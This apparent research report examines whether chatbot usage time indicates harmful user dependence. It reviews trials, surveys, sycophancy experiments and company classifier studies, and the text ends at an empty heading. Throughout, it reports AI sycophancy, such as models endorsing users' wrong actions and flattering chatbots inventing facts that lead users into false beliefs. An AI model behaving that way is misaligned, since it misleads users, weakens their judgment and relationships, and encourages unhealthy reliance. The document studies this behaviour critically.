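| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement (standard deviation) | Coefficient for daily time |
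|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 (0.77) | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 (0.92) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 (0.73) | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.20 (0.35) | +0.04 |

All four coefficients link heavier chatbot use to worse outcomes and are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for each), but they are small. The dependence score is the average of nine questionnaire items, so a difference of 0.10 is a little less than moving one answer up by one step, say from "never" to "rarely". A difference of 0.03 in loneliness is about a quarter of a step on one of eight items.

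The size of this association depends on the unit of time. The results section gives no unit beside the coefficients, though the graphs plot time in minutes. If the unit is one minute a day, someone who used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day longer than a similar participant would score one point higher on dependence, which is a large difference. Most participants stayed near the required five minutes, so few differed by that much. If the coefficients are standardised, someone one standard deviation above average in daily time would score only about 0.07 points higher, a difference too small to notice.

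Phang and colleagues also split the participants into tenths by total time spent using ChatGPT. The heaviest users showed statistically significant increases in emotional dependence and problematic use, and a significant fall in socialising. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. Emotional dependence was low overall, and its growth was concentrated among the people who used ChatGPT most. This is the trial's strongest evidence for treating time spent as a signal of harm. But the top tenth was only about 98 people, and a few badly affected users could have raised its average while most of the others were fine.

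The heaviest users also triggered the EmoClassifiers more often. Part of this may be an artefact of conversation length, because in the trial a single flagged message marked the whole conversation, and a longer conversation is more likely to contain one. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

### The revised results

The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, also reported effects of the assigned conditions. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot each day, those who used the engaging voice were 0.11 points less dependent at the end than those who typed, and slightly less lonely. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

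These findings haven't held up. The revised paper's abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but it does report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

There was already reason to doubt the apparent benefit of voice. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while those with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Comparing the two groups at equal times, such as six minutes a day, therefore matches unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which could make typing look worse than it is.

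The researchers randomised the conditions, so a difference between them would have been good evidence of cause and effect. After the revision, the remaining result is a correlation between outcomes and how much time participants chose to spend with the chatbot.

### Why time may not be the cause

A participant's partner might move out in the second week of the trial, leaving her lonelier and spending her evenings talking to ChatGPT. By the end of the month, the breakup would have caused both her high usage and her high loneliness score. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the trial wouldn't correct for this, because she wasn't lonely then.

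People may use chatbots more because they are doing badly, which would be reverse causation or something close to it. Phang and colleagues found that participants' emotional well-being at the start influenced both how much they used ChatGPT and how they were doing at the end. Lonelier people also showed more emotional cues in their conversations. In its summary of the research, OpenAI describes the links between extended use and worse outcomes as correlational rather than causal.

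The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so it would have counted any attachment formed in the first few days as part of a participant's starting point.

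About six in ten recruits (1,558 people) didn't complete the study. If people who disliked the chatbot left early, those who remained would be unusually fond of it. If people who were doing very badly stopped filling in surveys, the trial would have missed some of the worst outcomes. It's hard to say how this would affect the results overall.

The random assignment offers a rough test of whether more time does harm. People randomly assigned to the engaging voice spent 1.8 minutes more per day than those assigned to text. If each extra minute caused a 0.10-point rise in dependence, the engaging voice group should have been about 0.18 points more dependent. With over 300 people using each version of ChatGPT, the trial would probably have detected that difference, but the revised paper reports no significant effect. Either extra minutes do less harm than the correlation suggests, or the engaging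 voice has some benefit that cancels it out. But if the coefficient is standardised, the expected difference would be too small for the trial to detect.

### Does loneliness come first?

Surveys taken at one moment can't show which way causation runs. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* reports on a survey of 20,847 US adults by researchers at Mass General Brigham. People who used chatbots daily for personal reasons were more likely to have at least moderate symptoms of depression than people who didn't use AI. Chatbots may make people depressed, or depressed people may turn to chatbots because they want someone to talk to. A link between heavier use and poorer wellbeing also doesn't appear in every survey. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) reports on a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, in which the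 amount of use did not directly predict loneliness.

Following the same people over time is better because researchers can see which change comes first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every four months for a year. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted a later increase in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

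There may be a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and some become lonelier. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger because it comes from the better measure. As PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* notes, all the data were self-reported, and Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

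*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which followed companion users over time, found that people who interacted more intensively at the start had about twice the odds of still using chatbots at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95). Neither using the chatbot for companionship nor confiding in it predicted continued use, but using it for companionship predicted more intensive use later. The study also linked sustained companionship use to lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. These results suggest that heavy early use is a reasonable guide to who will keep using a chatbot, but not necessarily to who will be harmed.

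### Experiments that changed people's use

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by deciding at random who uses a chatbot, or how much. Chandra and colleagues did this in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), a five-week study run in July and August 2024. They assigned one group to use AI for social and emotional purposes and let another group of 60 people carry on as normal.

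Attachment to AI rose by 61 points in the assigned group and 28 points in the other. The assigned use therefore added about 33 points, although the margin of error extends from 2 to 64 points. Dependence scores rose by about 9 points in both groups, which could be due to chance, and the groups differed by less than one point. The margin of error for that difference was about 11 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Five weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop, which is why Suh and colleagues contacted the participants again a year later.

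Withdrawal scores, one part of the dependence scale, rose by 18 points among people assigned five weeks of emotional chats and by 16 points among people who carried on as normal. Without the comparison group, it would have been natural to conclude that the chats produced withdrawal symptoms.

Other experiments compared chatbot use with another activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, and the study did not find it more habit-forming than the games.

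In a two-week trial described by Lila Metko in the newsletter BrainPost, participants talked to a chatbot, talked to another person or kept a journal. Only the people who talked to a person became less lonely. Both kinds of conversation reduced negative moods compared with journaling. When participants were free to continue for another week, the share who kept talking to their human partner was more than twice the share who kept talking to the chatbot. Neither trial suggests that a few weeks of moderate use does the average person much harm, though the chatbot was a poor substitute for talking to a person.

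Time spent with a chatbot can also be measured in weeks of exposure instead of minutes per day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal processing to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. Over a month, the sadness people felt when conversations ended grew by about 2 percentage points a week in every condition, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. Their sense that the AI understood them and felt close to them fell by 1.7 points a week. Finding it harder to say goodbye to something that has become less rewarding resembles some descriptions of addiction, but a rise of a couple of points a week on a question about sadness is far from a clinical problem.

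### Two weeks without AI

The most direct test of whether using chatbots less helps is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

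Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to the 46th. The difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. The two-week group also met more people in person and reported more social support, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

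Most of these people used AI for practical things. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent purpose, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small exchanges that people would otherwise have with each other. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. If Zhao and colleagues are right, even the programmer may be slightly worse off, because she may no longer walk over to a colleague's desk to ask about a bug.

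There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. They could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the other group, which may be why 86% of them completed the final survey and 74% of the others did. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this difference in completion. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone whose self-worth depended on a chatbot might well have refused, so the trial may have left out the people with the most to gain or those who would have found the break hardest.

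In the trial, stopping AI use had practically the same effect on loneliness however much time people had been spending with AI each day. If time spent caused the harm, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because participants estimated their own daily time, which people do badly. The trial also excluded anyone below 15 minutes a day, so it couldn't compare heavy users with very light ones.

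When people took a break from ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held their accounts for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. This suggests that providers could better identify the people who would gain most from a break by looking at account age than at daily minutes of use.

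## Why would it matter where a person's validation and beliefs come from?

Extra minutes with a chatbot may do little damage on average, but someone who relies on one bad source can go wrong in very few minutes. This is the main reason to consider dependence as well as time. The reasoning is easiest to follow for beliefs, because we can use simple arithmetic to work out how much evidence a source's agreement provides. It is harder to apply to validation, because people want approval for more than the information in it.

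### Three friends or one adviser

Suppose a woman suspects that her manager is trying to push her out. She thinks it's as likely as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. She describes what happened to three friends, who each think it over separately. Each friend is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, each "yes" doubles her odds. If all three agree, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

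If she instead asks one equally good adviser three times, the first "yes" raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the other two shouldn't change them because they only repeat the first. If the adviser agrees with everyone, it would have said "yes" whatever her manager was doing, so she should stay at 50%.

| Who agrees with her | Justified odds | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent friends | 8 to 1 | 89% |
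| One good adviser, asked three times | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| An adviser who always agrees, asked three times | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The danger is that she gives the adviser who always agrees as much weight as three friends. She would then be 89% sure with no more evidence than when she started, and the provider would have logged a few minutes of use.

The friends' agreement is evidence that she is right because they might have disagreed. Suppose each friend independently says "yes" two-thirds of the time when she is right and one-third of the time when she is wrong. Each "yes" then doubles the odds that she is right, and each "no" halves them. If she starts at even odds, two friends who agree and one who doesn't would leave her at 2 to 1.

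Real friends are less reliable than this because they hear only her side, they talk to each other, and some of them flatter her. Real chatbots are better than the third adviser because they sometimes disagree. So how much a chatbot's agreement is worth, and whether people give it the right weight, are empirical questions.

### Do people overrate a chatbot's agreement?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out a more general version of the third case. They imagine a person who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. If the person doesn't realise this and updates by Bayes' rule, they grow more confident with each example. But a large group of such people,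 with different starting hypotheses, gets no closer to the truth.

They tested this with a number puzzle. Each of 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule and said how confident they were. They then saw another sequence from a chatbot and guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Somebody who guessed "going up by twos" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel encouraged, but that sequence fits both rules, so it doesn't show which is right.

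When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 14.1% when it chose sequences to contradict their guess and 5.9% when they used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. Participants' confidence grew about as much with the ordinary version as with chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. The study took the median participant 5.4 minutes, and participants were solving a puzzle and had no reason to care which rule was right.

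Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect a person from a flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user discussing a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the wrong answer. With one that always flattered and could invent facts, this happened half the time. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly.

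But the simulated user gets all its evidence from the chatbot, so the result applies best to people who rely on the model alone. Someone who also heard from impartial sources would have a better chance of recovering.

The best counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment in which 1,500 people were given decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. Even the more sycophantic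 chatbot didn't push people further apart than deciding alone did.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In the example above, this would mean that the chatbot's agreement is worth less than a good friend's but more than nothing, and that the average person weighs it roughly correctly. Chatting also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. These findings should reduce worry about typical users making typical decisions. They are less reassuring about someone like the student, because none of the decisions was about whether the participant was a good person, and a few of the 1,500 participants could have failed to discount flattery at all without changing the average much.

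### Self-worth that needs a steady supply

The student wants to know whether he is a good person, but he also wants to feel like one, and the feeling wears off by the next night.

Building on William James, Jennifer Crocker and Connie Wolfe argued in *Contingencies of self-worth* (2001) that successes and failures move a person's self-esteem above and below its usual level, but mainly in areas where the person has staked their worth, such as grades or looks. They called these areas contingencies of self-worth. A questionnaire that Crocker and colleagues developed covers seven that are common among college students, including virtue and other people's approval, which both seem to apply to the student.

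Crocker and Park (2011) review the evidence. In one study, students applying to graduate school recorded their self-esteem for two months. The more a student's self-worth depended on academic success, the more their self-esteem rose on days when a school accepted them and fell on days when one rejected them. Among the students whose self-worth depended on it most, the falls were much larger than the rises. In an experiment on approval, participants met a stranger, and some were then told that the stranger hadn't liked them. Among those who were told this, people who based their self-worth more on approval felt worse about themselves afterwards. There was no such pattern among participants who heard nothing. However, an earlier experiment by Leary and colleagues found that disapproval hurt people whether or not they thought they depended on approval.

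On this theory, people seek boosts to their self-esteem and avoid situations that might lower it. A chatbot that always approves would be very attractive, because it offers the boost without the risk. The student's sister might hesitate, be tired of the question, or mention the time he forgot her birthday. Every night that he asks the chatbot instead, he avoids a small risk of feeling terrible, but he also misses a chance to learn that she can be annoyed with him and still think well of him. This is a prediction from the theory, since none of the studies that Crocker and Park review involved chatbots.

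They also argue that chasing self-esteem can get in the way of what people need. Here they draw on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that well-being depends on three needs:

- **Autonomy:** acting from your own values and choices.
- **Competence:** being able to do things well.
- **Relatedness:** having close relationships in which people care about each other.

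Praise can feel like progress on all three without providing any of them. If the student's chatbot calls him a thoughtful friend, that doesn't make him a better friend or mean he has visited anyone. Crocker and Park describe something similar among students who staked more of their self-worth on academic success. They studied longer but got no better grades, once the researchers had adjusted for personality and other contingencies of self-worth.

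*Always Want to Use it for Everything* uses the same three needs to interpret written accounts from 290 young adults. Participants described handing tasks over to a chatbot, feeling their own abilities fade and then feeling inadequate. The paper interprets these accounts as showing threats to autonomy and competence. The 74 people who said they were dependent didn't score as dependent on existing questionnaires, so either the questionnaires miss something or people use the word more loosely than researchers do. The study didn't measure whether anyone's needs were unmet.

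### Experiments on sycophantic advice

The best-known experiments on how validation affects people come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one case described by the news site The Decoder, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

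Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an endorsing or critical chatbot. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes.

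| Outcome of the live chat | Sycophantic chatbot compared with critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1 to 7) | About 1 point higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (1 to 7) | About 0.5 points lower (10%) |
| Trust in the chatbot | 6 to 9% higher |
| Intention to return with similar questions | 13% higher |

The effects on belief and repair were larger in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

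These effects appeared after a single short conversation, so counting hours of use would have missed them. A test for dependence would probably have missed them too, since the participants were ordinary adults who presumably had friends. Although the paper's title mentions dependence, the experiments measured trust and willingness to return, which satisfied customers of any business also show. Dependence matters more after the conversation, because someone who trusts only the chatbot won't discuss the argument with a friend who might tell them to apologise.

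The experiments' biggest weakness is that they compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral chatbot. The critical chatbot might have made people more contrite, in which case the sycophantic one's effect was smaller than it appears in the table. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

In the later paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, some of the same researchers (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a neutral chatbot by using a second model to strip validating language from a chatbot's replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different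 outcomes, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that some of the original effect came from the criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether easy approval from a chatbot displaces other people. For three weeks, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems four times a week with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it, and were nearly as inclined to seek its advice as that of close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people.

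So in three weeks the chatbot changed how people felt about their friends but didn't replace those friends. The researchers found that satisfaction fell mainly because the chatbot came close to making people feel as understood as their friends did. This is what you'd expect if a chatbot's approval crowds out approval from other people, but the effects were small, and it isn't known whether they grow over months or level off. When 500 other people tried all three kinds of chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

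### When is dependence harmful?

Everybody depends on other people for most of what they know. The philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a physics paper that had 99 authors. No single author could have done all the work or checked it, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concluded that deferring to someone who knows more is often more rational than insisting on thinking for yourself. So a useful test for harmful dependence has to distinguish it from the kind people have on a good doctor.

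The table applies four possible criteria to the student, a patient who relies entirely on one competent doctor, and a woman whose illness keeps her at home and who on most days has only a chatbot to talk to.

| Would this criterion count their dependence as harmful? | The student | The patient | The housebound woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rely on one source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They couldn't notice if it were wrong | Probably | No, if failed treatment would shake her trust | Depends on what she trusts it about |
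| It impairs their daily life | No | No | Not unless it makes her illness or isolation worse |
| They wouldn't endorse it on reflection | Unclear | No | Probably not |

Dependence partly means relying on a single source, and the example of the three friends shows why that matters. But treating any such reliance as harmful would wrongly flag the patient, along with anyone who has one accountant. Counting sources can also miss real problems. Someone might consult three different chatbots, but all 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users more than humans did. If chatbots share a bias, consulting three of them is closer to asking one adviser three times than to asking three independent friends.

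**Inability to notice error** is a better explanation. The patient can't check her doctor's reasoning, but she would notice if she kept getting sicker, and she could ask for a second opinion. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith similarly consider it healthy to rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia if the source is reliable and the person would trust it less if it weren't. The programmer would notice errors because bad code fails her tests. The student couldn't tell if his chatbot called every user good, because his evenings would look the same.

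People can't easily tell when they have this problem. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Some questions, such as "Am I a good person?", also have no agreed answer to check against. For these, about the best anyone can do is see whether the person would take a different answer seriously if it came from somebody who knows them.

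Functional impairment is fairly easy to recognise, and using it as the test for harm avoids flagging people with unusual but harmless habits. But impairment may appear late. If someone decides not to apologise to a friend after talking to a chatbot, nothing in their life is impaired that week. They may lose the friendship a year later, when nobody will connect the loss with the conversation.

Askell and Carlsmith propose that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn how to write it. The standard works well for that case, but because it leaves the decision with the user, it would also allow someone to decide that they simply enjoy a chatbot's company.

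A thumbs-up at the end of a chat doesn't show that the user would approve of it on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more highly than average, but some who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and wished they had trusted their own intuition. A person's reflection can also depend on the model. If the student wonders whether he relies on his chatbot too much, the obvious step is to ask it. A fairer test would be to show him how it answers other people who ask the same question, then see whether he still wants its opinion every night.

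The most defensible standard probably combines the second and fourth criteria. A person meets it when their trust in the model wouldn't fall if it were wrong about something that matters to them, and they would object to this if they saw it clearly. Impairment then shows how urgent the problem is. This standard depends on what people would do in situations that may never arise, which is hard to learn from a questionnaire and harder to learn from a log.

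It does at least give sensible answers about isolated and disabled people. The chatbot gives the housebound woman a source where she had none. If it's an honest adviser, it can raise her justified confidence from 50% to 67% on a question she previously had to settle alone. If it always agrees with her, it adds nothing to her knowledge, but it may still be good company, since comfort doesn't have to be evidence. She would score highly on many measures of dependence because she would be upset to lose the chatbot, but taking it away wouldn't give her more contact with people.

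Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weaker social ties. That counts against the idea that isolated users are especially susceptible, but it doesn't show that they are safe, and an online sample may include few people as cut off as she is. A chatbot that starts as an added source of validation could also later replace other people. If her health improves and an old friend offers to visit, she could be less likely to say yes because the chatbot has made other people seem like hard work.

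## Can conversation records show that a user depends on the model?

AI companies keep records of what people write as well as how much, so in principle they could look for dependence directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and several university groups have tried this with classifiers, which can find conversations in which someone sounds attached to the model, hands it a decision or builds a false belief with its help. It is much harder to tell from a conversation whether the person has anyone or anything else to rely on.

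### Emotional dependence in company figures

OpenAI uses detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. On a strict reading, the taxonomy for emotional reliance covers only attachment that is exclusive and also interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The student might not qualify, because his fifteen minutes a night haven't yet made him lose a friend or fail an exam.

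In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people if the share hasn't changed.

If the test counts a user whenever at least one of their messages shows signs of attachment, we can divide one percentage by the other to estimate how often flagged users send such messages. The average flagged user sends a fifth as many of them as the average ChatGPT user sends messages of any kind (0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.2). If people send 50 messages a week on average, that would be ten messages, which is a fifth of what a flagged user with average usage writes but only 2% of what someone who sends 500 messages writes. So we can't tell from the two percentages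 whether the flagged users are moderate users who talk about their attachment a lot or very heavy users who rarely mention it.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, and that any useful test for something this rare will produce false alarms. One of its example conversations begins with a user saying that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. Someone might write that after years of isolation or after one disappointing evening, and the message alone wouldn't show which.

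Others have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from OpenAI's 0.15% estimate than OpenAI did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of developing, "pathological emotional dependence". It describes emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. A person could easily show heightened attachment in one week's messages without having most of these features.

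Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted conversations instead of people. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations and used Clio, a tool in which language models label and summarise chats so that staff see general patterns rather than individual transcripts. They removed requests to write stories, blog posts and other content, and kept the 131,484 conversations (2.9% of the total) in which people had an emotional or psychological reason for talking to Claude. Most of these were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

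These figures do not measure dependence. Anthropic set out to study typical use, and said it did not examine extreme usage patterns or the reinforcement of delusions. It also did not analyze individual users, and acknowledged that this made emotional dependence difficult to study. The study would have counted two hundred conversations with Claude about loneliness the same way whether they came from one person or two hundred.

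The study found that people's language usually became slightly more positive between the start and end of supportive conversations. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude doesn't generally reinforce negative patterns, but noted that it couldn't tell whether the improvement lasted or led to dependence. Each of the student's conversations would count as a small improvement, because he arrives worried that he is a bad person and leaves feeling better, even though he comes back the next night.

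A newer study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked for people asking what they should do in their own lives. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. About 6% of these were requests for personal guidance. Of those requests, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Filtering for unique users stops a few heavy users from dominating the results, but it also removes the repetition that might reveal someone like the student.

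| Data | What the study counted | Share | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | People active in a week |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | Messages |
| Claude, 2025 | Affective use of any kind | 2.9% | Conversations |
| Claude, 2025 | Companionship and roleplay | Under 0.5% | Conversations |
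| Claude, 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% | Conversations, after filtering for unique users |

Only the ChatGPT figures estimate attachment. The Claude figures describe what people talked about, and most people who ask whether to take a job presumably don't depend on the answer.

The 2026 study is more useful for showing where dependence would be risky. A classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People can't easily check an answer on either subject. A person who relied on Claude alone for advice about their marriage would therefore be getting it in an area where Claude's agreement was less trustworthy than usual.

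### Beliefs, judgments and decisions

The most detailed attempt to find dependence of other kinds is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues searched for three kinds of disempowerment potential. The woman who suspects that her manager is pushing her out could run into any of them:

- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude tells her that the manager is definitely plotting against her, though it has heard only her side.
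- **Value judgment distortion potential:** She asks whether it's wrong to resent the manager, and treats Claude's verdict as final.
- **Action distortion potential:** Claude writes her resignation letter and she sends it unchanged.

The researchers call these "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what somebody really values or what is true about their life. The manager may in fact be plotting, and the letter may say exactly what she wanted.

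Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. Two of them, attachment and reliance, are close to what this report means by dependence. The table gives simplified versions of the top two levels on each scale. The lower two are "none" and "mild".

| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
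| Value judgment distortion potential | The user regularly asks it to decide what is right | The user trusts only its moral guidance |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
| Authority projection | The user ranks its judgment above their own | The user submits to it completely |
| Attachment | The user says it understands them better than anyone | The user doesn't know who they are without it |
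| Reliance and dependency | The user has difficulty functioning without it | The user can't get through the day without it |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute distress or facing a major upheaval | The user is in a crisis or immediate danger |

The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. As with the EmoClassifiers, the analysis began with a screening step. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one on the seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Finally, models summarised the flagged conversations, and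 the researchers grouped similar summaries to find common patterns.

### How good were the ratings?

To check the first stage, the researchers ran both stages on 5,000 conversations from people who had clicked Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The first stage discarded about 12% of the conversations that the second stage rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

To check the second stage, a human rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human unless the human had said "severe". An error of one level can also affect the study's main results, which depend on the line between mild and moderate.

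Because there was only one human labeller, we also don't know how often two people would have agreed. Sharma and colleagues describe their method as giving a broad picture rather than precise estimates, which seems right. It should be good enough to detect large differences between subjects. A company would need much better evidence that the ratings are correct before contacting individual users because of them.

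### Rates by subject

Severe reality distortion potential was rare, appearing in about 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability. At a hundred million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

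The rates varied a lot by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

This is a serious problem for any measure that counts use without regard to subject. Suppose the programmer has 100 conversations with Claude about code in a month, while someone else has 13 about his girlfriend. If both are typical for their subject, we'd expect fewer than one of the programmer's conversations and about one of his to have moderate or severe potential. But if we scored them by number of conversations, her score would be almost eight times his. Since software is a large share of Claude use, a list of its heaviest users would probably include many programmers.

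A company could count only conversations about personal subjects. That would exclude most programmers, but the company would have to analyse what people write. It would also leave many false alarms, because about 92% of conversations about relationships did not have moderate or severe potential.

Conversation length may be more informative when the subject is personal. In one group of severe reliance cases, people consulted Claude 40 to more than 300 times in a single conversation, about things as small as whether to shower or eat first. But some severe cases, in which users treated Claude as a romantic partner and dismissed human relationships, had only about five exchanges, so a minimum length requirement would have missed them.

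The researchers also found a pattern much like the student's, which they rated as moderate reliance. People repeatedly asked Claude the same question in slightly different words, and kept going after promising to stop. Claude often pointed out that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed. These people were easy to find because they repeated the question within one conversation, whereas the student asks once a night.

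### Does dependence go with distortion?

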